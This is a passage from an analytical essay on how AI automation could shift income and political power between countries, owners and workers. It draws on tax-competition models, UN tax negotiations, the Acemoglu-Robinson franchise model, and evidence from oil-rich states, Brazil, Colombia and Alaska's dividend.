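Nearly 200 governments therefore make separate claims to the human share of output, and most of them govern countries that own very little AI. Speaking as Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026) that five companies control 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. A country without AI companies loses income that goes to foreign owners, just as it loses income that AI systems keep, unless other governments agree to share it.

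### Why poor countries could stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' abundant but badly used labour. A rich country has to invent something new to grow, while a poor one can make its workers much more productive by importing existing machines and methods. South Korea did this after rejecting advice to specialise in rice. Like much of East Asia, it began by using cheap labour to manufacture simple goods for export, then moved on to more complex ones.

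In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz argue that this route closes when machines replace labour, because low wages give a company no reason to move a factory that has no workers. Trammell and Patel take up the argument and conclude that countries' incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. A country with a twentieth of the rich world's income can now catch up in about a century if it grows by 5 per cent a year and rich countries grow by 2. Under full automation, it would still have about a twentieth even after five centuries.

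Korinek and Stiglitz also show how a country could become poorer outright. In their model, world output is

$$Y = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $K$ is the world's capital, $L$ is its unskilled labour and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. A poor country owns no capital and exports goods made by hand, so its income rises and falls with the wage, $(1-\alpha)Y/L$. Automation raises $\alpha$. With suitable units, firms gain from automating whenever $K/L$ is above 1, but wages fall if

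$$\frac{K}{L} < e^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose $K/L$ is 3 and automation raises $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.5. World output rises by 12 per cent, but the poor country's income falls by 7 per cent. If the winners and losers lived in the same country, their government could tax the winners to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this across borders.

The loss may be temporary. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, which pushes wages up again. In the example, once the return on capital has fallen back to its old level, the poor country's income is 30 per cent higher than before automation, though the country has still fallen behind because world output is 56 per cent higher. This recovery depends on capital still requiring workers to operate it, and on no other input being scarce. If land or minerals run short, Korinek and Stiglitz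 find that the owners of those resources can take the whole gain and leave workers permanently worse off.

AI could also help poor countries directly, for example by advising farmers on soil and weather. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend a strategy built on farming and services as well as manufacturing. They admit that the services easiest to export, such as call centres, may also be the easiest to automate.

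### What natural resources can pay for

Countries with the right resources still have something to sell. Trammell and Patel observe that American companies are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates because of its oil, not its workers. Korinek and Stiglitz had expected AI to reduce the demand for energy and raw materials on balance, which would have made oil exporters poorer.

The limit is the roughly 5 per cent of world income that goes to natural resources. If the poorer half of humanity owned all of these resources, each person in that half would receive about $1,400 a year at today's level of output. But foreigners own much of the natural resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

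Resource income can make a few countries with small populations rich. A country of ten million people with a tenth of the world's resource income would have $56,000 per person. But resource income can't replace catch-up growth for billions of people unless resources' share of world income rises a great deal, which Trammell and Patel think probably won't happen for a long time.

### How fast a tax base can leave

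A country with neither AI companies nor oil could try to attract foreign-owned robot factories and tax them. Trammell and Patel think such factories could go almost anywhere, since they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby. A factory in Malawi would raise Malawi's GDP, but the profits would go to its foreign owners, and Malawi would keep only the taxes and land rent. The owners could also easily leave for another country.

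Investors wouldn't have to ship any machines to shift capital to a country with lower taxes, because they could direct new investment there. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment then goes to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that with a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. With a return of 100 per cent, this takes a year at most.

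Trammell and Patel add that faster depreciation speeds this up. If capital earns $r$ after depreciation and wears out at a rate $d$, and the investor puts all the proceeds into the low-tax country, the time until it has twice as much is

$$n = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln(1+r)-\ln(1-d)}$$

| Return after depreciation | No depreciation | 10% depreciation a year | 30% depreciation a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.0 year |
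| 20% | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 100% | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |

AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year, so a country that raised its tax could have half as much invested in chips as its rival after one year, even at an ordinary return of 5 per cent. The value of its own chips would fall by 30 per cent in that year and by about two-thirds in three years. A tax base made of chips can therefore shrink quickly even without explosive growth. The calculation assumes that investors move everything in response to any difference in tax, but a data centre also needs a building, a power supply and a grid connection, which can take years to get. Trammell and Patel mention international waters and outer space as further places where capital might escape taxation altogether.

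The threat that capital will leave lowers taxes even if none does. Suppose that capital income worldwide falls by 1 per cent whenever the fraction owners keep falls by 1 per cent. Governments acting together would then raise the most money with a tax of 50 per cent, by the formula used earlier for the difference principle. A government acting alone also loses capital to its neighbours, so its tax base falls by more. If it falls by 4 per cent instead of 1, the rate that raises the most money for that government is 20 per cent. If every government charges 20 per cent, none attracts capital from the others, and together they collect 36 per cent less than they would at 50 per cent.

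### A tax on capital everywhere

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a progressive tax on capital in all countries. Every government able to host factories would have to impose it, or the others would have to punish those that didn't. So far, tax havens have been easy to punish because they are small. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America if they hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. A haven full of self-sufficient robot factories might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

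Governments can instead tax owners where they live, since people move less readily than investments. They then need other governments to report what their residents own abroad. This would help the United States tax its billionaires but wouldn't help a country that has none.

Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?* notes that governments discuss measures against tax havens mainly at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. They are now also negotiating a general convention on tax cooperation at the United Nations. Thomas Piketty writes in Internazionale's *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo* (2026) that 125 countries voted for the process in 2024, nine voted against, including the United States, and 46 abstained, including the Europeans. Article 6 of the draft, on taxing the largest fortunes, already provides for cooperation against tax evasion by the rich. Piketty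 hopes it will also make billionaires contribute where they profited from poor countries' resources. Negotiators are discussing it in Nairobi until 10 December 2026.

The General Assembly is due to vote on the convention in September 2027, and Valori expects the countries of the global South to supply the simple majority needed. Putting it into effect will be harder, because countries must then ratify it and the UN can't force them to apply it. Valori reports fears of a "tax jungle" in which North and South follow different rules.

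The OECD has got further with a 15 per cent minimum tax on large multinationals' profits, which more than 130 countries endorsed in 2021. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt groups with a parent in the United States, where most leading AI companies are based, from the tax's main cross-border rules.

### Taxing companies where their customers are

A company can move its data centres more easily than its customers. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest formulary apportionment, which adds up a multinational's worldwide profits and divides them between countries by a formula. This would make it pointless to book profits in a tax haven. The campaign group Tax Justice Network estimates that multinationals' profit shifting costs governments $475 billion a year, according to *UN-Steuerkonferenz*, a German news report.

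The choice of formula greatly affects how much profit poor countries can tax. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $10 billion, and a poor country has 3 per cent of its users but only 0.3 per cent of its sales, because those users mostly use the free version. A formula based on sales lets the country tax $30 million of the profit, while one that gives equal weight to sales and users lets it tax $165 million. Korinek and Stiglitz say that sales are the hardest measure to manipulate, but warn that using them may put developing countries at a disadvantage.

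The UN talks include a separate protocol on cross-border services. An early draft covered cloud computing, search and the supply of user data, according to The Next Web's *UN draft protocol would expand nations’ right to tax tech giants*. It would probably cover AI subscriptions too. Under OECD rules, a country can tax an online seller only if the seller has a fixed base there, the Kenyan tax lawyer Lyla Latif explains in taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*. The July 2026 draft would also let a country tax automated digital services if the users live there or generate data there, according to ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*.

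The draft leaves the maximum tax rates on revenue blank, so it is still unclear how much this would raise. Companies could choose to pay tax on profit instead, with a "reasonable allocation" between countries. The UN's existing model treaty has a stricter formula, which multiplies local revenue by the company's profit margin and taxes 30 per cent of the result. A company with local sales of $100 million and a margin of 20 per cent would have a taxable profit of $6 million, and a 25 per cent tax would raise $1.5 million. The formula would raise nothing from an AI company that was still making losses. Tax Justice Network's *Submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026) asks negotiators to do more work on apportionment formulas.

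The protocol also depends on the company's home country subtracting the foreign tax from what the company owes at home. Without this credit, the company pays twice and may pass the cost on to its customers. ICTD finds that most large exporters of services don't grant the credit unless a treaty obliges them to, and only 11 per cent of low-income countries' service imports come under a tax treaty. Low-income countries can already tax foreign AI services, but their own citizens may end up paying. The United States has left the talks, so the protocol wouldn't oblige it to credit taxes that American AI companies pay abroad.

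Earlier OECD talks tried to give customers' countries a right to tax digital companies. Negotiators spent years defining automated digital services and then dropped the definition, according to the Committee on Fiscal Studies, University of Nairobi (2026), which wants the UN to avoid such categories. South Centre's *Towards a UN Protocol for Taxing Cross-Border Services in a Digitalized Economy* (2024) proposes that large rich and developing countries settle the design at the G20. That was unlikely in 2026, when the United States chaired the G20. After the UN's August session, PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026) still reported major differences over taxing rights and existing treaties.

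### Britain's proposed fund and foreign shares

A country can also get a claim on foreign AI income without a treaty, by buying shares in the companies. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain, which would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help to create private value. An earlier grid connection, for example, would be worth a lot to Microsoft, which has received offers of British connections for 2033.

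In Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, Byrne adds that the state should charge a proper price for anything scarce it allocates, keep a royalty or stake when companies profit from public data, and tax exceptional monopoly profits. The dividends could pay for savings accounts for young people.

Byrne's fund would grow out of the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which invests in British firms, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*. At a 5 per cent return, £500 million would pay each person in Britain about 36 pence a year. Paying everyone £1,000 a year would take a fund of roughly £1.4 trillion. Charging for grid connections could raise money from foreign companies, but only if France or Ireland didn't offer similar connections for less. A fund that held only British firms would miss most AI profits if those profits arise abroad, so Britain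 would need to buy foreign shares as well.

Foreign shares are safe only if the companies' home governments respect them. If Congress passed the Sanders bill, a British fund that owned 1 per cent of an American AI company would keep about half of its stake, and the American public would own the other half. The US government could also block foreign purchases on security grounds or tax dividends paid to foreign shareholders.

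A more basic problem for poor countries is that they have little money to invest. The *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* counts 100 major sovereign wealth funds, which together hold over $15 trillion but belong to only 67 countries.

### Payments from rich countries to poor ones

Countries with no AI companies, valuable resources or savings would have to rely on transfers. Korinek and Stiglitz would like supporters of a universal basic income to take "universal" literally and include everyone in the world, not just people born in countries that can afford it. *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, by the campaign group Equal Right, proposes a global fund that would pay such an income, partly because AI companies took their training data from all over the world.

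One per cent of world output would pay everyone about $140 a year now, and $1,400 if output per person rose tenfold. With that growth, rich countries could fund a meaningful payment with a much smaller share of their income. They would still have to agree to it every year, and as a group they have never met the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Trammell and Patel consider redistribution between countries even more utopian than a global capital tax.

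Korinek and Stiglitz think rich countries have a selfish reason to share with poor countries, which might turn against globalisation if they saw it as a way of extracting money from them. This threat is serious as long as rich countries need poor countries' workers, minerals and customers. Automation would remove the need for the workers, and people who had lost their wages could buy little.

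## Why governments and owners might stop needing the population

Automation could weaken claims on output within a country as well as between countries if the people who own the machines or run the government no longer needed those who live on wages. Every tax and dividend described so far depends on the government continuing to pay, and until now governments have needed most people's work, taxes and obedience.

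### What makes people's claims hard to ignore

The most familiar source of leverage is the ability to stop work. Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* gives the example of truck drivers, whose strike can halt a whole economy. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes two strikes over automation. Hollywood screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months in 2023 and won a rule that studios can't treat AI-generated content as source material. American dockworkers failed to get a total ban on automated cranes and gates in 2024 but won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups won these terms while employers still needed them, and a dockworkers' strike would not hurt a port that already ran without them.

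Governments also need people's money. Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67 per cent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of Britain's. A government funded this way gains when its people become healthier and more skilled, so it has a reason to pay for hospitals and schools.

Armies and police forces have so far consisted of people, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that this restrains governments. If a government mistreats its soldiers' families, the soldiers may overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers can also refuse orders. As a last resort, the population can revolt.

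Voting lets people influence the government without striking or rioting, but an election result takes effect only if the losers and the army respect it.

Borretti adds that people must be able to act together to use any of this leverage. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were poor, illiterate and scattered. Soviet citizens could read and had telephones, but the state watched and censored what they said to each other. Borretti also doubts that new jobs would restore the leverage that automation removes. Many people might find work as personal chefs, fitness instructors or podcasters, but a strike by all the podcasters would cause little disruption. Full employment could therefore solve the income problem but still leave workers with no power to defend their share.

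### Why elites gave people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why the rich men who ran nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In their model, a poor majority can revolt only in some years, for instance when a slump or a lost war has weakened the government. A revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. The elite can try to prevent it by paying transfers or giving everyone the vote.

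A promise to keep paying transfers isn't credible, because the elite will stop once the danger has passed. The vote solves this problem by letting the poor set the tax themselves every year.

Suppose a poor person earns $y$, and the most that taxes and transfers can add is $T$. In any year there is a chance $q$ that the poor can revolt, and people give next year's income a weight of $\beta$ relative to this year's. If the elite pays transfers only when it faces a threat, then from a year of threat onwards a poor person can expect a weighted average income of

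$$y + T\,[1-\beta(1-q)]$$

A revolution gives each poor person $\mu \bar{Y}/\lambda$, where $\bar{Y}$ is average income, $\mu$ is the fraction of the economy that survives and $\lambda$ is the poor's share of the population. With the vote, the same person gets $y + T$ every year.

For example, let average income be 100. The poor are 80 per cent of the population and earn 40 each, while the elite earn 340 each. The government can tax at most half of all income and shares the revenue equally among everyone, so $T$ is 30. A revolution destroys half the economy, and $\beta$ is 0.96.

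| What happens | Average income of a poor person |
|---|---|
| No concessions | 40 |
| Transfers under threat, which comes in 1 year out of 10 | 44 |
| Transfers under threat, which comes in 9 years out of 10 | 67 |
| Revolution | 62.5 |
| The vote | 70 |

Temporary transfers are enough to prevent a revolution only if the elite faces a threat in at least 74 per cent of years. People who can constantly threaten the elite may therefore get money without the vote, but people who can rarely do so need the vote to secure any money. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state decades before it became a democracy in 1919.

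In the original version of *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the elite extends the vote at the first serious threat of revolution if threats are too rare for transfers to work. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected this claim, which was too strong because people who expect to get the vote soon may accept a year of transfers and wait. But when threats are rare, an elite that never intends to share power still can't prevent a revolution with transfers alone.

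British history fits the model fairly well. Years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The next extension of the vote, in 1867, followed a slump and riots in London's Hyde Park, and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927.

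Other explanations fit some of the same events. Elites may have come to believe in wider voting rights, rival parties may have wanted new supporters, and the middle class may have pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably contributed, especially when women got the vote. If so, democracy may depend less on fear of revolt than their model implies.

An elite can also hand over property, which is harder to take back than a promise. Under threat from communism, South Korea redistributed half its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both societies stayed relatively equal, and neither became a democracy until much later.

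### What automation changes in the model

Automation would affect nearly every term in the model, and the effects don't all point the same way.

| Term | Possible effect of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor people's own income | Falls with wages | Revolt becomes more attractive |
| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Falls if machines replace police and soldiers | Revolt becomes less attractive |
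| Fraction of the economy that survives | Rises if machines run without their owners, falls if owners can disable them | Unclear |
| How often people can threaten revolt | Falls if surveillance stops them organising | Promises of transfers become less credible |
| The most that taxes can add | Rises if taxes no longer discourage work, falls if owners can hide or move their capital | Unclear |

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that every revolt succeeds. If a revolt could fail and leave the poor with nothing, the poor in the example would gain from trying only if their chance of success was above 64 per cent. Below that, the elite wouldn't have to offer them anything. But if automation had already cut the poor's income from 40 to 10, they would gain from trying at any chance above 16 per cent. It therefore matters a lot whether wages collapse before or after machines take over the work of soldiers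 and police.

Taxes are limited because owners can avoid them by taking production out of the market. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a modern version. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits and on the wages of its cooks and cleaners. If it switched the factory to making robots that cooked, cleaned and grew food for the family, there would be no sales or wages to tax. If such arrangements lowered the maximum tax in the earlier example from 50 to 20 per cent, the vote would be worth only 52 to a poor person, less than a revolution would be.

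The model also assumes that an elite can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by saying that excluding people becomes harder once they can vote and have formed parties. That is a reasonable simplification for a theory of how democracy began. But most people in rich countries already have the vote, so the main question about automation is whether they could lose it, a possibility the model excludes.

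### Arguments that democracy would weaken

The best-known argument that the population could lose political power is that AI would reverse the political effects of industrialisation. Trammell and Patel attribute it to Garfinkel, who reasons that industrialisation gave economic power to masses of workers who could easily organise, so they would lose political power once AI made them unnecessary. Industrialisation also made democracy less threatening to the rich. Voters could divide a landowner's estate without much loss, but a factory was useless if divided, and its owner benefited from the schools that voters wanted. In an automated economy, owners would gain nothing from educated workers, and people without wages would have strong reason to vote for very high taxes. The rich would then have more reason to fear democracy, and ending it would be less risky for them.

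A related argument, the "intelligence curse", is named after the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would earn nothing by educating children who would never work. It might also fear falling behind a rival that spent the money on computing power instead. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but somebody would have to pay those teachers. The argument is strongest for governments that don't face real elections. Elected governments already spend heavily on care for people who will never work again, because voters want it.

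Taxing AI companies to fund a basic income could make the political problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues observe that people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer need them for revenue. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems to advise them and write laws, and voters would find it hard to follow or challenge the resulting decisions.

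Carvalho imagines the most extreme outcome but presents it as unlikely. A feudal lord had enormous power over his peasants but needed them to grow his food, and he lived among stewards, butchers and blacksmiths to whom he owed customary duties. Owners with capable robots would not need anyone else, and Carvalho thinks they might withdraw from the rest of society and lose any sympathy for it, leaving most people in poverty or worse.

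*AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) describes a slower decline that requires no robot army. Inequality gives the rich more influence and increases corruption and public discontent, all of which weaken democracy. A weaker democracy then does less to reduce inequality, and a sudden loss of jobs could speed up this cycle. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, inequality makes revolt more tempting and so leads to democracy. The two accounts are compatible if inequality strengthens democracy only where the poor can threaten the rich.

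Bell and Korinek recommend both economic and political measures. They want governments to steer AI towards helping workers, strengthen unions and stop taxing labour more heavily than machines. They also recommend public funding of election campaigns and letting citizens decide parts of public budgets. The economic measures can work only while employers need people. Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless to try to keep labour essential for ever. If they are right, societies would have to rely mainly on the political reforms.

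### Whether owners would still need customers

Even if companies didn't need people's work, they might still want people to have money. Saint-Paul (2025) examines this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, using a model where the owners of large firms already control politics.

People in the model want one of each good and buy them in a fixed order, starting with necessities. Each good has one owner who controls the modern way of making it. Owners need skilled staff to run their firms. When AI replaces those staff, the middle class disappears and everyone earns the same low wage from unskilled work. Owners can restore people's spending by taxing their own profits to pay a basic income.

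Suppose the wage is 100, each good sells for 10, and it costs 5 to make. The table shows the results per worker.

| Tax on profits | Basic income | Goods each person buys | After-tax profit per good | Total after-tax profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 33% | 20 | 12 | 3.3 | 40 |
| 67% | 50 | 15 | 1.7 | 25 |

The owner who makes the twelfth good sells nothing without the tax and earns the most when the tax is 33 per cent. If that owner set policy alone, everyone would get a basic income of 20. But if owners compete by offering politicians money, the basic income falls to zero. A 33 per cent tax would cost the makers of the first ten goods, which are necessities, about 17 in total and bring the makers of the other two less than 7, so the makers of necessities outbid them.

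Some owners might want to restrict AI. According to Saint-Paul, a luxury producer who sets policy would rather redistribute income, but might keep skilled workers in their jobs if the state couldn't collect enough tax. If lobbying determines policy, owners as a group would block AI if they expected it to lead to high taxes, for example because of popular pressure.

The model gives reason to doubt that companies would fund a basic income to protect their own sales. Companies that sell food and other basics would keep their customers without one, since everyone still earns a wage. If robots also took the unskilled jobs, even these companies would lose most of their customers and might support some payment. But Saint-Paul assumes that ordinary people have no political power, so the model can't show that they would lose it.

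### People who hold claims without working

Retired people are the clearest evidence that a large group can keep its income without working. They can't strike, and few could fight. Yet Borretti thinks the baby boomers are the most powerful group in every Western country, and suggests that the people with the jobs and the guns leave the system alone because they don't want chaos. Carvalho thinks the welfare state is unaffordable but accepts that governments can't dismantle it, because the political consequences of ending a programme like Social Security would be too severe.

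Pensioners have some advantages that people in an automated economy might lack. Workers expect to retire, so a worker who votes to cut pensions is voting to cut her own. Soldiers and police officers have retired parents, which gives them a personal reason to support pensions. The owners of automated firms would never expect to live on a basic income, and robots that replaced soldiers and police would have no parents living on one. Pensions therefore show that votes and shared expectations can protect people who don't work, at least while workers, soldiers and police share those expectations.

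Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to reward hard work. They might also be able to equalise income from capital without making people fear for their other rights, because voters already see capital income as less fair than income from work.

This reply is right about the cost of redistribution but less reassuring about power. If the maximum tax rate in the earlier example rose from 50 to 90 per cent, democracy would raise a poor person's income to 94 instead of 70 and reduce a rich person's to 124 instead of 220. The rich would then have a stronger motive to prevent democracy. Bigger transfers would also make it easier to keep people quiet without giving them the vote. This would work if people posed a threat in 39 per cent of years, compared with 74 per cent before.

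Trammell and Patel also question whether people must be useful to have power. The ability to do great damage may be enough, and AI might spread that ability widely, for example by helping people engineer viruses. A laid-off worker could in theory threaten to release one unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year. Such a threat would be a crime today, but they call its illegality a political fact, not a technological one. They hope that societies can deliberately give people enough power to demand a say without enabling them to cause a global catastrophe, much as people started going to the gym when their jobs no longer kept them fit.

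Such threats would be a poor replacement for strikes. A strike mostly hurts the employer and can end with a deal, while a virus kills people who have nothing to do with the dispute and can't be recalled once released. The public would probably support a government that took such weapons away. Blocking roads or cutting power to data centres would be closer to a strike, but automated police could learn to prevent that. Still, the argument does show that people can be economically useless without being powerless.

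Existing rights would also slow any change. Courts, parties and constitutions wouldn't disappear as soon as wages did, and owners depend on the same courts to protect their property from each other and from the government. Taking away the rights of millions of people could alarm owners too, for the reason Assadi gives in the case of Alaska. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as a single player, which leaves out divisions within it.

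Rights have been lost before, however. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. New restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year. French democracy was very new, so this is weak evidence about countries that have held elections for a century. But it shows that Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that the vote is permanent can fail even where workers are still essential.

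### How much of the argument has evidence behind it

The historical part of the argument has the best support. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) finds strong evidence that democratic reforms follow temporary falls in output and are more likely after large popular movements, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts. But this evidence is about how people gain democracy, and they could keep it for different reasons.

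Transformative AI would very likely also weaken strikes and make governments less dependent on taxes from wages, since both follow almost directly from machines doing the work. If automation were only partial, however, strikes could remain powerful. Services make up about 80 per cent of the French economy, but Borretti notes that workers in the rest can still paralyse the country. If a few thousand technicians were still needed to keep the power stations running, they might have more leverage than ever.

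Some evidence suggests that AI helps governments suppress protest. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases reduced further unrest. But human police still acted on the information, so the research provides little evidence about whether a government could do without the loyalty of its police.

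The claim that established democracies would then stop serving their people is still conjecture. Rich countries have moved most of their workers out of farms and factories without becoming dictatorships. Borretti replies that the workers who are still essential protect everyone else, but dislikes this answer because it is hard to disprove. On this view, democracy could look healthy until the last essential job disappeared. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, thinks faster growth and governments' ability to respond may soften AI's effects in advanced democracies.

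No country has yet combined free elections with an economy that hardly needs workers. The nearest cases are oil-funded states, whose governments can manage without most people's taxes but still need people as soldiers and police.

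## Evidence from states that live on resource income

Kuwait's government gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from oil and charges its citizens no income tax. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, meaning one funded mostly by income from an asset such as oil rather than by taxes. If governments look after their citizens because they need the tax revenue, rentier states should be less democratic and provide worse services. Researchers have tested both predictions.

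### Whether oil prevents democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to relate each country's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, to its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. Ross controlled for income, earlier levels of democracy, the Muslim share of the population and OECD membership. A one-standard-deviation increase in oil dependence lowered the score by 0.49 points. Countries as dependent as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points.

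Oil lowered the score most in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a new oil field that exported $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points. If the average income were $8,000, the same field would lower it by only 0.16 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little rent.

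The evidence on taxes is weaker. Countries that relied more on taxing people and companies were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. Most of the effect must have other causes, and Ross suggests that oil money also pays for patronage and security forces.

Saudi Arabia and Norway differ in much besides oil, so comparing countries can mislead. When Ross compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) extended this approach with data going back to 1800. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined, only 8 tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

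Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil began to hinder democracy around 1980. Oil producers became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries democratised much faster. Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country analysis did not include this comparison. After 1980, countries that produced less than $100 of oil per person became democracies at more than twice the rate of those that produced more. With the dividing line at $500, countries below it became democracies at five times the rate of those above it.

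Andersen and Ross think the change came from nationalisation. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the companies' assets or negotiated better contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Haber and Menaldo's data therefore cover about 175 years in which governments rarely received most of the oil money and about 30 in which they did.

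This explanation is plausible, though Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove it. The size of the effect is also uncertain. If the change happened in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person, which is one standard deviation, lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it happened in 1984, the loss is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross also cite research finding that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. That is reassuring for rich democracies, where most of the income from AI is currently earned.

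AI profits now go mainly to private companies, as oil profits did before the nationalisations of the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, putting AI profits in public funds would increase the danger to democracy, because governments would then collect the money themselves. But leaving the profits with private owners also has political risks, which studies of governments' oil income don't measure.

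### Windfalls and local taxes in Brazil and Colombia

Comparing towns within one country removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. Brazil's federal government pays municipalities according to population brackets, so a town's payment jumps when its population passes a threshold such as 10,189. Towns just above and just below a threshold are otherwise much alike. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012) used these jumps to study 1,202 municipalities with fewer than about 51,000 people, which federal auditors had chosen by lottery.

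A 10 per cent increase in transfers raised the share of municipalities with any irregularity by 4.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 79 per cent. It raised the share with severe violations, such as fraud or rigged contracts, by 7.3 points, compared with an average of 46 per cent. The share of the mayor's challengers with a degree fell by 2.7 points, and the mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 points.

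Brollo and colleagues explain that voters can see public services but not theft. A mayor with a bigger budget can steal more and still provide the services voters expect. Politics then attracts less able candidates, which makes it easier for the mayor to win re-election.

In their VoxEU column *The political resource curse*, Brollo and colleagues accept that larger transfers may still improve services for residents, and cite evidence that earlier transfers in Brazil improved education. Their study also compares larger transfers with smaller ones, so it can't show whether a government spends local taxes better than a windfall.

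Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, made that comparison for 969 Colombian municipalities between 2005 and 2011. Property tax revenue rises sharply when the national geography institute revalues a town's land and buildings, and the institute largely decides the timing. Oil royalties rise and fall with the world price, which no Colombian town can influence. Martínez could therefore estimate how each kind of revenue affected services.

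An extra 10,000 pesos of property tax per person, worth about $4, raised school enrolment by 1.4 per cent and improved an index of water quality by 14 per cent. The same amount in royalties had less than a tenth of the effect, and possibly none, even though the law required municipalities to spend at least 75 per cent of royalties on education, health and water until they met certain targets. They could spend most of the property tax as they liked. Neither kind of revenue reduced infant mortality.

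Higher royalties also made it more likely that a national watchdog would find a mayor guilty of misconduct and remove them from office. Martínez suggests that people watch the government more closely when it spends their money. Protests about local services became more common when property tax rose and less common when royalties did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Martínez's explanation is therefore less well established than the difference in services.

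A windfall can also displace taxes. In *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast*, Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón (2025) studied a 2012 reform that redistributed Colombia's mining royalties. Municipalities that gained royalties collected less tax, and their total income stayed about the same. Those that lost royalties collected more tax, but not enough to make up for the loss.

These results support the view that governments treat taxes and windfalls differently, even in a country with local elections. A government that replaced taxes with AI income might therefore face less public scrutiny. It could instead pay all the income to citizens and tax part of it back, as some economists have proposed for Nigeria's oil, so that people would notice what the government costs them.

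### Alaska's dividend

A 1976 amendment to Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Legislators can't spend the principal, but they can spend the investment income with a simple majority vote. The fund began with $734,000 and has grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). That is roughly $125,000 for each Alaskan.

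Governor Jay Hammond wanted Alaskans to have a personal reason to protect the state's Permanent Fund, so the state began paying them an annual dividend in 1982. The original plan gave more to longer-term residents, but the US Supreme Court struck it down, and everyone received the same $1,000, worth more than $3,000 today. For the next three decades, the state used a formula that set each year's total payout at roughly half of the fund's average income over five years. In 1999 the government asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's income for government spending, and 83 per cent said no.

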